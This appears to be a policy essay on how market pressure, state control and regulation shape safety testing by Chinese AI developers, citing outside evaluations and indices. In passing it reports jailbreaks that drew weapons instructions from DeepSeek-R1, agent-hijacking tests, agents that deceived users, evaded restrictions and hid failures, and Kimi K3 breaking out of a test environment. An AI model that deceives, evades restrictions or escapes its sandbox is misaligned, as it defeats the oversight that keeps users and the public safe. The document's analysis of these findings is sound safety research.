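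Thorough safety testing also needs chips, especially when a model must attempt long tasks many times. In a hypothetical example, a set of tests takes 100,000 hours of chip time. A developer that can rent more chips at $2 an hour pays $200,000. A developer that has no spare chips and cannot get more must take them from its customers. If those customers would have paid $6 an hour, the tests cost it $600,000 in lost sales. By limiting the supply of chips, export controls could therefore make testing more expensive in China than in California, even if the tests use the same number of chips.

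The shortage may also reduce what a company loses by launching its next model a month late, because a company that already has more customers than it can serve gains less by attracting new ones. It could still lose existing customers to a better model or miss a chance to raise prices. The effect on caution is therefore uncertain, but the shortage gives a developer more reason to cut back on tests that need a lot of computing than to shorten the wait before a launch.

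Chinese-made chips could ease the problem. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, and Z.ai said it tested GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese hardware. But the largest developers will probably get new supplies first. Meinhardt and colleagues note that small companies already concentrate on a single main model, while Alibaba has the resources for a family of models.

### Foreign customers and foreign courts

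Some Chinese developers seek growth abroad, which exposes them to pressures their government does not control. DeepSeek has customers in the United States, and Z.ai is exploring partnerships with global cloud companies that would run its models locally and share the revenue.

Foreign customers could demand better safety testing, but so far governments have mostly asked whether they can trust a Chinese supplier at all. The United States banned DeepSeek from government agencies' systems in October 2026, according to reports linked in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. If a ban applies regardless of what a company does about dangerous capabilities, it gives the company no reason to do more.

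Foreign courts are a clearer threat. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California, claiming that its video generator copied their characters. They asked for up to $150,000 for each of about 500 works, or $75 million in total. MiniMax had earned about $53 million in the first nine months of that year. Chinese developers therefore do answer to courts, at least if they sell abroad.

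The case concerns copyright, where the victims are rich companies that can easily show whose product made the image. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attackers had used. They might also struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer with no business or property in their country. DeepSeek faces less legal risk than MiniMax because someone who downloads its model may never deal with the company.

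### What the state can override

A government can weaken market pressure by covering a company's losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation of such rescues a soft budget constraint. He studied socialist economies, where state companies that lost money could usually count on subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. Their managers had little reason to watch costs and kept asking for more investment.

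How a soft budget constraint affects an AI developer's caution depends on which losses the government covers. Suppose testing a model for another month would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales but prevent $500 million of expected harm, half of which the developer would bear. The developer would wait, because the delay would save it $250 million. If the government covered half the developer's losses from an accident, waiting would save it only $125 million, so it would release the model without the extra testing. If the government also covered half of the lost sales, waiting would cost the developer only $100 million, and it would wait again. A patient state owner that tolerates slow sales but punishes accidents would make a developer more careful than the market does.

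China's AI start-ups do not seem able to count on a state rescue. Chinese media used to call six of them the "AI tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By 2025, Baichuan had turned to medical AI and 01.AI had stopped competing to build the largest models. Baichuan's investors included state funds, but their backing did not keep it at the frontier. State investors also joined a DeepSeek funding round, but it was not a rescue because private investors were eager to take part. The government might still rescue DeepSeek if it got into trouble, because the company is now much more important to China than Baichuan ever was.

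State support can also bring customers. Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026) reports that companies backed by China's semiconductor fund have usually gained state-aligned customers and protection from regulators. DeepSeek began winning official customers before it took any state money. By March 2025, at least 72 local governments had connected its models to their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse* reported that the three state telecom companies, which together have over a billion users, had adopted them too. DeepSeek still faced competition despite this official adoption, and because its weights are free, official users could run its models without bringing it much revenue.

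Some of the investors in DeepSeek's second round could also have influence as suppliers or customers. They include China Mobile, China Telecom and several chip companies, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). A state telecom company without voting rights can still decide whether to buy DeepSeek's services. If it objected to a release, Liang would have to consider that DeepSeek might lose a large customer.

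The Chinese Communist Party can also influence companies from within. Its rules call for a Party branch wherever at least three members work. In state companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but in private companies its formal powers are much weaker. State-linked investors have also bought special shares, usually 1%, in Chinese subsidiaries of large internet companies. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, such a stake came with one of three board seats. A state body also holds 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. These arrangements seem mainly meant to control what people read and watch, and there is little sign that officials use them to decide how long a company tests a model.

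Owners of Chinese AI companies cannot freely sell them to foreigners. In 2020, China began requiring an export licence for algorithms that recommend content, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite reports that the government restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives. An American founder who disliked government policy could look for a foreign buyer or move abroad, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may have neither option.

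The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering". It argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence private companies, from registration rules to the allocation of computing power, that it rarely needs to seize one. Officials also have reason to leave companies some freedom, because frontier developers need ambitious engineers and demanding customers to keep improving. Managers therefore respond mostly to the market in normal times. The government can overrule them when it cares enough about a decision, but each intervention may make the company less competitive.

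### How close the insulated developers are to the frontier

The worry about developers escaping market pressure applies best to state-run developers, which seem to be well behind commercial ones. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, 22 models from five Chinese companies ranked above the best American open-weight model on December 4, 2025, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The five were Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the delivery company Meituan. Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had a model in the top 25, although both publish open weights. The ranking is a year old, measures what users like rather than dangerous capability, and cannot include models that a government keeps secret.

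Sber sells AI services in Russia and has public shareholders, but the state controls it and its banking profits can pay for AI that loses money. Sanctions limit its access to advanced chips. Humain and G42 have plenty of money, but both need American export licences for the chips in their data centres. The American government could therefore ask them for safeguards that neither their customers nor their owners require.

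DeepSeek is the most important borderline case. Its outside investors can neither vote nor leave soon, so the worry about missing shareholder pressure applies to it, but it still competes for researchers, chips and users. It is also much closer to the frontier than the state-run developers. Tech Times reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek estimated the gap at two to three months.

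Beijing could also create a state-run frontier developer by taking over a company already at the frontier. According to the Cairo Review, this might happen in a war, after a serious AI accident, or if one company became indispensable and resisted the government's guidance. Even then, the Cairo Review expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over chips. Formal ownership would come last, partly because the company's best researchers might leave and its work might slow. A takeover would free the developer from market pressure, but could also make it fall behind the frontier.

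## How much safety work do Chinese developers do and publish?

Leading Chinese developers publish much less about the safety of their models than leading American developers do. How much safety work they do is harder to establish, because a company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results. Most of the evidence about how the Chinese models behave comes from outsiders who tested them after release.

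### Published test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 of the models, or 3.6%, the firm found a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. Only nine of those results were available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

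They set a fairly strict standard, which the Arabic news site Arab48 describes. They searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful output, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). A general statement that a company had tested its model did not count, and a result for a flagship model did not count towards its smaller versions.

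The rule about smaller versions can greatly change a company's rate. Suppose one company releases a model in ten sizes and another releases only the largest size. If both publish the same tests, and only for their largest model, the first company's rate is 10% and the second's is 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against using the rates to rank companies by safety. For the same reason, the rates would be a poor guide to whether start-ups such as Moonshot disclose more than large companies such as Alibaba.

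The 3.6% figure is also hard to interpret because SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. But under the same rules, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would probably count as undisclosed, and Google's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro would miss the launch deadline by weeks. Including small variants and research models would lower the American rate further. The American leaders would probably still do much better than the Chinese companies, but their rate would be well below 100%.

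Another of SemiAnalysis's findings depends less on counting rules. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One report of such tests on a flagship model would have changed that finding.

Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch. Late results are a bigger problem for open-weight models, which many of these companies release, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

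Companies also do safety work that the SemiAnalysis count leaves out. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a non-profit grades AI companies, credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. It also reports that Alibaba has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in a company-wide security team. These are signs of effort, but they don't let outsiders check whether a particular model is safe.

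DeepSeek has published at least one unflattering result. It reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on similar models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project, who write the newsletter, needed only about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make explosives and poisons. Their tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running, also left them unconvinced that the problem was solved. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system.

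### What outside testers found

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

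GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests in a test, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks in which it had to turn a software flaw into a working attack and nobody stated a malicious purpose, so a criminal could get help by not mentioning the crime.

A model that rarely refuses such work can also help defenders. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which collects observations from China's main AI conference, mentions that GLM-5.2 helped the defenders during the Hugging Face break-in after an American model had refused.

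GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to take control of the agent. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. When an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

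Market pressure would produce roughly this pattern, because a hijacking hurts Z.ai's customers while a biological attack would mostly hurt outsiders. But one model is weak evidence for this explanation, especially since the American models did better on both biology and hijacking.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it had published results for coding but none for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. The model's refusals suggest that Z.ai had done safety work it did not publish. They do not show that Z.ai had checked whether the model could help with a serious attack, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests without measuring what the model could do if it complied.

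CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but it ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. GLM-5.2 may therefore look less safe than it would be for an ordinary customer. The comparison is still reasonable for judging the risk from attackers, who could download the model themselves and retrain it not to refuse. CAISI did not try retraining it. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival, though it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

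Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and assessed it more favourably. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, the new version was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. But it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of restrictions on how to do it, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in their break-ins. Fangcun's chief executive said this problem was common across the industry. The newspaper gives no scores, and Fangcun has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need outside testing, so the result deserves less weight than one with published figures.

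Chinese AI agents have behaved similarly in other tests. According to the Indian Express, Reuters reported in early October that the agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden their failures.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, uses to test models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a new version of the platform in July and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Some of that rise may come from changes in the platform. The rise also does not show that Chinese models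 in particular became more dangerous, because the 15 developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Chinese government also has models tested, but outsiders learn little from the results. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published tests of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". CAICT kept most of the results anonymous.

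Because companies volunteer for these tests, anonymity makes recruitment easier, but it also removes most of the market pressure the results could create. A bank choosing a model to write its software could not find out which two to avoid, and the developers of the other 13 could not use their better ratings to win its business. CAICT opened a new round of tests in 2026 and promised to issue certificates and publish results. This will give companies a commercial reason to improve if CAICT names those that do badly as well as those that pass.

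Chinese safety tests have not always lasted. In 2025, the political scientist Jeff Ding checked on three of them in *Abandoned?*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He found that CAICT updated its tests the most regularly. He later corrected his claim that CAICT had narrowed its tests, because he had missed its detailed assessments of coding models.

### Grades and promises

The Future of Life Institute's index combines published evidence with companies' survey answers. Seven experts, one based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for four of the six subjects.

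| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
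| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. They did better on current harms, such as poor privacy or unsafe answers to users, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. This fits CAISI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had some working safeguards, although the company had published no tests of them.

The grades are not fully independent of the SemiAnalysis count, because the experts have little to reward when a company publishes nothing. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. The difference between Z.ai's score of 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4, is therefore not meaningful. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is too far above both to dismiss the gap for these reasons.

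Authoritarian government can't explain the whole ranking. Mistral, a private French company, and xAI, an American one, operate in democracies with free courts and newspapers, yet they received the same failing grade as DeepSeek. A lack of money doesn't explain it either, since Alibaba and xAI can both afford thorough tests. Capability may matter more, because the top three companies in the index also build some of the most capable models, which governments, journalists and the companies' own staff worry about most.

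Z.ai's and DeepSeek's safety grades rose and then fell within a year. Both companies failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). They rose to a D in December 2025, when Alibaba received a D-. By July 2026, Z.ai had slipped to a D- and DeepSeek had failed again, while Alibaba still had a D-. A panel of experts assigns the grades using its own judgement, so such small changes may be due more to the grading than to the companies.

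In December, the institute credited Chinese regulation with giving companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than their Western rivals had, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. It cited mandatory content labels and incident reports, and voluntary national standards for managing risk. In the July edition, however, the institute said the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own safety leadership. It also called leaving the danger from highly advanced AI entirely to the government "complete passivity".

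Graylin and colleagues, who visited Chinese developers in July 2026, had a similar impression. They report that frontier companies there generally treat safety as complying with rules and do little safety research on their own initiative. Several people at the conference told them that American chip controls lead developers to cut corners on testing, though Chinese companies also want the controls lifted for commercial reasons.

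Voluntary promises have not closed the gap. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries, including Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar domestic commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. When Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded the domestic commitments that summer, DeepSeek did not take part.

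A year later, the record had barely improved. The institute's July 2026 index found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so Z.ai was still breaking its Seoul promise more than a year after frameworks were due. The leading American developers published frameworks, but the institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have since loosened or dropped pledges to pause. A published framework therefore does not guarantee that a company will pause, but it does let outsiders see when the company changes its commitments.

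Signs of more safety activity appeared in the autumn of 2026, mostly too late for the SemiAnalysis count or the index. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and Moonshot had restricted its Kimi model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A staged release matters for a company that publishes open weights because the company can look for problems while it still controls the model, but only published tests would show whether it does so.

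### Why the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more

The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from a state-backed institute that has far less to sell than commercial developers do. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets two limits for each type of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable danger. If a model stays below the yellow line, its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. Above the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

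The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None of the recent frontier models they tested crossed a red line. AI Frontiers called the work a significant step forward, partly because it covered risks that Chinese testers had largely neglected, but still judged Chinese evaluation much less mature than American and British evaluation.

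The laboratory depends on public money, and it published what Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. This seems to contradict the fear that developers outside the market will neglect safety, but the laboratory differs from the two companies in more than ownership.

The laboratory loses less by publishing than a company like Z.ai does. If Z.ai reported that its new model could help criminals attack a bank, it might lose customers, alarm investors and attract regulators' attention. The laboratory sells much less, and it can report dangers in other developers' models without losing sales. Its researchers also build their reputations on published work, so a safety paper may help their careers even if it brings in no revenue.

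Sales alone do not explain which developers publish safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI sell far more than Z.ai and publish far more about safety. While its founder was its only funder, DeepSeek published detailed technical papers but no safety framework, so freedom from outside shareholders was evidently not enough to make it produce one.

State control is not a sufficient explanation either, because CAICT is also a state institute and it hides the names of the models it rates as dangerous. The organisations' different jobs may explain more. The Shanghai laboratory develops methods for evaluating AI and presents them to foreign researchers, which would be hard to do in secret. CAICT needs companies to volunteer for its tests, and they might stop if it embarrassed them.

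The laboratory's framework has also placed little burden on it so far. Its own models are well behind the frontier, and none of the models it tested in 2025 crossed a red line, so the framework did not require anyone to stop. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause because it expected the pledge to become burdensome. Nobody knows whether the laboratory would keep its promise if a model the government badly wanted crossed a red line.

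The laboratory would also struggle to apply the framework to other companies. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, points out that it builds frontier models, receives government support, operates commercially and might evaluate its competitors' models. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to those models before release, or that a bad result would affect whether regulators approve them.

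SemiAnalysis's data could help separate the effect of selling from that of ownership. It covers 857 releases, of which 741 are models meant for products and 116 are for research. If the same companies publish safety results more often for their research models, commercial caution probably explains part of their silence, since the owners are the same in both cases. If the rates are similar, the laboratory's lack of sales is a less convincing explanation.

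To test the effect of ownership, researchers could check how often the laboratory publishes dangerous-capability tests of its own InternLM models before release, including unfavorable results, and compare this with private companies whose models are about equally capable. The laboratory's reports on other developers' models cannot show that effect.

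## What does an authoritarian state put in place of market discipline?

Before putting a new chatbot online, a Chinese company must assess the model's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing system as the main clearance for generative AI services. No American agency has a comparable routine power to hold up a release. But officials can only control dangers they look for, and they may not learn of others until after an accident.

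### What the rules cover

The filing system for generative AI is based on interim rules from 2023. Graylin and colleagues write that these rules focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. The State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to apply the rules lightly, with quick but narrow bans that would not deter honest innovation.

Once a service is open to the public, its provider must label the content it generates. Since September 2025, the rules have required both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which helps platforms recognise synthetic videos and images.

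That same month, TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, published guidelines for AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. They sort incidents into four levels by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Companies must notify regulators of significant incidents.

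If a chatbot leaked the medical records of a million users, its provider would probably class this as a level 2 data incident, contain the leak, perhaps by suspending the service, and report it. It is unclear whether the same company would have to tell anyone if it found, while training its next model, that the model had tried to copy itself to an outside server. The guidelines don't mention loss of control, and they are written for companies that provide services.

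The rules have a similar gap for open weights. Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including Alibaba and DeepSeek staff, explained in *Science* that China regulates AI service providers but exempts research and open-source release. A company can therefore face close checks on its chatbot but few on the weights it publishes. The Chinese filing system was also not designed to catch accidents during pre-release testing, which is when the year's worst American accidents happened.

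The scope of the rules partly reflects who enforces them. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. His agency works with CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, and with emergency bodies linked to the industry and public security ministries. The Ministry of Public Security separately regulates companies' network security. Asia Society finds no Chinese agency that both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has the authority to act on them. It finds a similar gap in the United States, where the people who know how to test models cannot block a release.

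At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, people close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Paul Triolo, who also attended, was more impressed. A leading safety researcher joked to him that he could have written President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety himself. Triolo thinks the Chinese debate, which long equated AI safety with public order, is beginning to include loss of control and weapons.

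Official documents support Triolo up to a point. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly adds loss of control, though according to Asia Society, version 2.0 already included that risk a year earlier. In February 2026, the state institute CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China. These documents are only guidance, and the AI clause China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no new duties. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle.

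Rules about content can still reduce some catastrophic risks. Under the emergency guidelines, a chatbot that shares hacking techniques is a content incident, and the CAC could add questions about pathogens to its assessments without creating a new agency. Adapting this system to loss of control would be much harder, because checking a model's answers doesn't show what it will do when it can run code for several hours.

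### The warnings about OpenClaw

Officials moved faster when a danger reached ordinary users. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers or in the cloud, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On February 5, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, that some plugins were malicious, and that the agent might misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

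The warnings reached a large audience. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and people forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely, while an industry alliance began testing the cloud companies that host it. AI Safety in China describes a response of advice, standards and tests, but no general ban.

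In this case, the state strengthened market pressure, because customers could learn from the warnings what to look for in a safe product. The misread instructions that concerned CNCERT also resemble the problem behind the American break-ins, in which agents did things nobody had asked for. But OpenClaw was not a Chinese company's flagship product, so officials could criticise it without embarrassing a national champion. Their openness about it is weak evidence that they would be as frank about an accident at DeepSeek.

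### The October export proposal

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of them concern AI, and the draft would ban the export of six of those and require a licence for the other 17. The table lists the main items, based largely on the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

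| Technology or activity | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of Chinese data | Ban |
| High-performance agents for defence and similar settings | Ban |
| AI that finds software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence |
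| Weights, source code and design of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence |
| Some chip designs and technology for very large computing clusters | Licence |
| High-quality translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages | Licence |
| Foreigners' use of a model through an app or an online connection | None |
| Technology already in the public domain | None |

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best by certain measures. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount of computing. Four recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below that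 limit.

The bans and licences were a draft. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), an article the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on December 3, still describes them as a proposal. But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

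China's commerce ministry gave safety as a main reason for the export controls. It warned that terrorists or criminals could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and said its controls would ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The ban on AI that writes malicious code fits this explanation, as does a proposed ban, in the biomedical part of the list, on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous.

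Other parts look more like protection of valuable technology. Safety is one of the measures that can put a model in the top ten. A company could therefore need an export licence for a model because it was unusually safe, which makes sense only if the aim is to keep good technology at home. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to ITHome's copy of its questions and answers. An outdated model has little strategic value, though criminals may still find it useful.

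In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), consultant Ryan Etzcorn reads the proposal as a signal from Beijing in industries where China has a growing advantage. The draft would also make it harder for foreigners to buy Chinese developers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the proposed rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

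The exemptions are hard to explain by safety alone. Letting foreigners use a model through the developer's own service is defensible, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry also promises automatic licences for releasing restricted AI technology as open source, so approval would be easiest for the one kind of export that nobody can reverse.

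Registration did not stop such releases either. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTalk points out that the draft could hurry developers, because the controls will not apply to technology that is already public when they take effect. A company with a large model almost ready would have a reason to publish it before then.

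Officials may not separate the two aims. ChinaTalk quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The aims coincide when a tool is both valuable and dangerous, such as an AI that finds unknown flaws in banking software, but they conflict when the Chinese state wants the tool for itself. Asia Society describes military groups that monitor commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. An export ban would not stop a company from supplying those users.

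### Why the companies reduced hacking ability

In November, Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking skills and better defensive ones. Tencent had removed some hacking functions from Hy4 before its release. Alibaba released its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its weights. Ding and Anderson write that these changes followed a series of government signals, including the export proposal, but they quote no company citing the proposal as its reason.

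Given the dates, the proposal itself is unlikely to be the only cause. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot announced in October that it had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and Tencent announced its limits on Hy4 in November, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Developers usually have to choose training material well before a launch, so at least some of this work probably began before October 16.

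But the companies may have known what was coming. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that officials had met large technology firms to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. A company that expected a ban on exporting AI for cyberattacks had good reason to make sure its next model clearly fell outside the ban, even if nobody ordered it to.

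The companies also had reasons of their own. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and a company that wants foreign business customers would not want to be known as criminals' preferred supplier. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, although it did not attack other companies. In November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models could soon do real harm through hacking and later through biology.

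Some of the new precautions went beyond the export draft. Alibaba said it had strengthened Qwen4-Max's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, although the draft doesn't control what a chatbot says about making such weapons. Thorbecke reports that Tencent also published outside tests of Hy4 for frontier risks. The companies seem to have been responding to more than the draft, perhaps to the alarm over the American break-ins or to criticism of how little Chinese developers publish about safety.

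A simpler explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights is commercial. The company wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and it earns more when customers rent its best model than when they can download it. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates its move towards closed flagships to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, more than a year before the export proposal. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin in July that Alibaba's approach was a business decision and that officials had not pressed them to close their models. The export draft gave Alibaba little reason to close its models, since it offers automatic licences for open release. The company still planned to publish smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

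The state therefore probably had more influence on the models' hacking ability than on the decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Comparing the models that companies sell at home with those they sell abroad could help reveal the government's aim. The Russian technology site CNews says developers may have to maintain separate versions for the two markets. If only the foreign version had weaker hacking skills, the aim would look like strategic control. If both versions did, safety would be a better explanation, because Chinese hospitals and banks would benefit too.

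The reductions may not achieve much in any case. Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max without material meant to improve attacks but kept knowledge that helps find and repair software flaws, and finding flaws is also part of an attacker's work. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving out attack material balances cost and effect well for open-weight models, but that no method removes the risk completely.

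### What the regime has to fear

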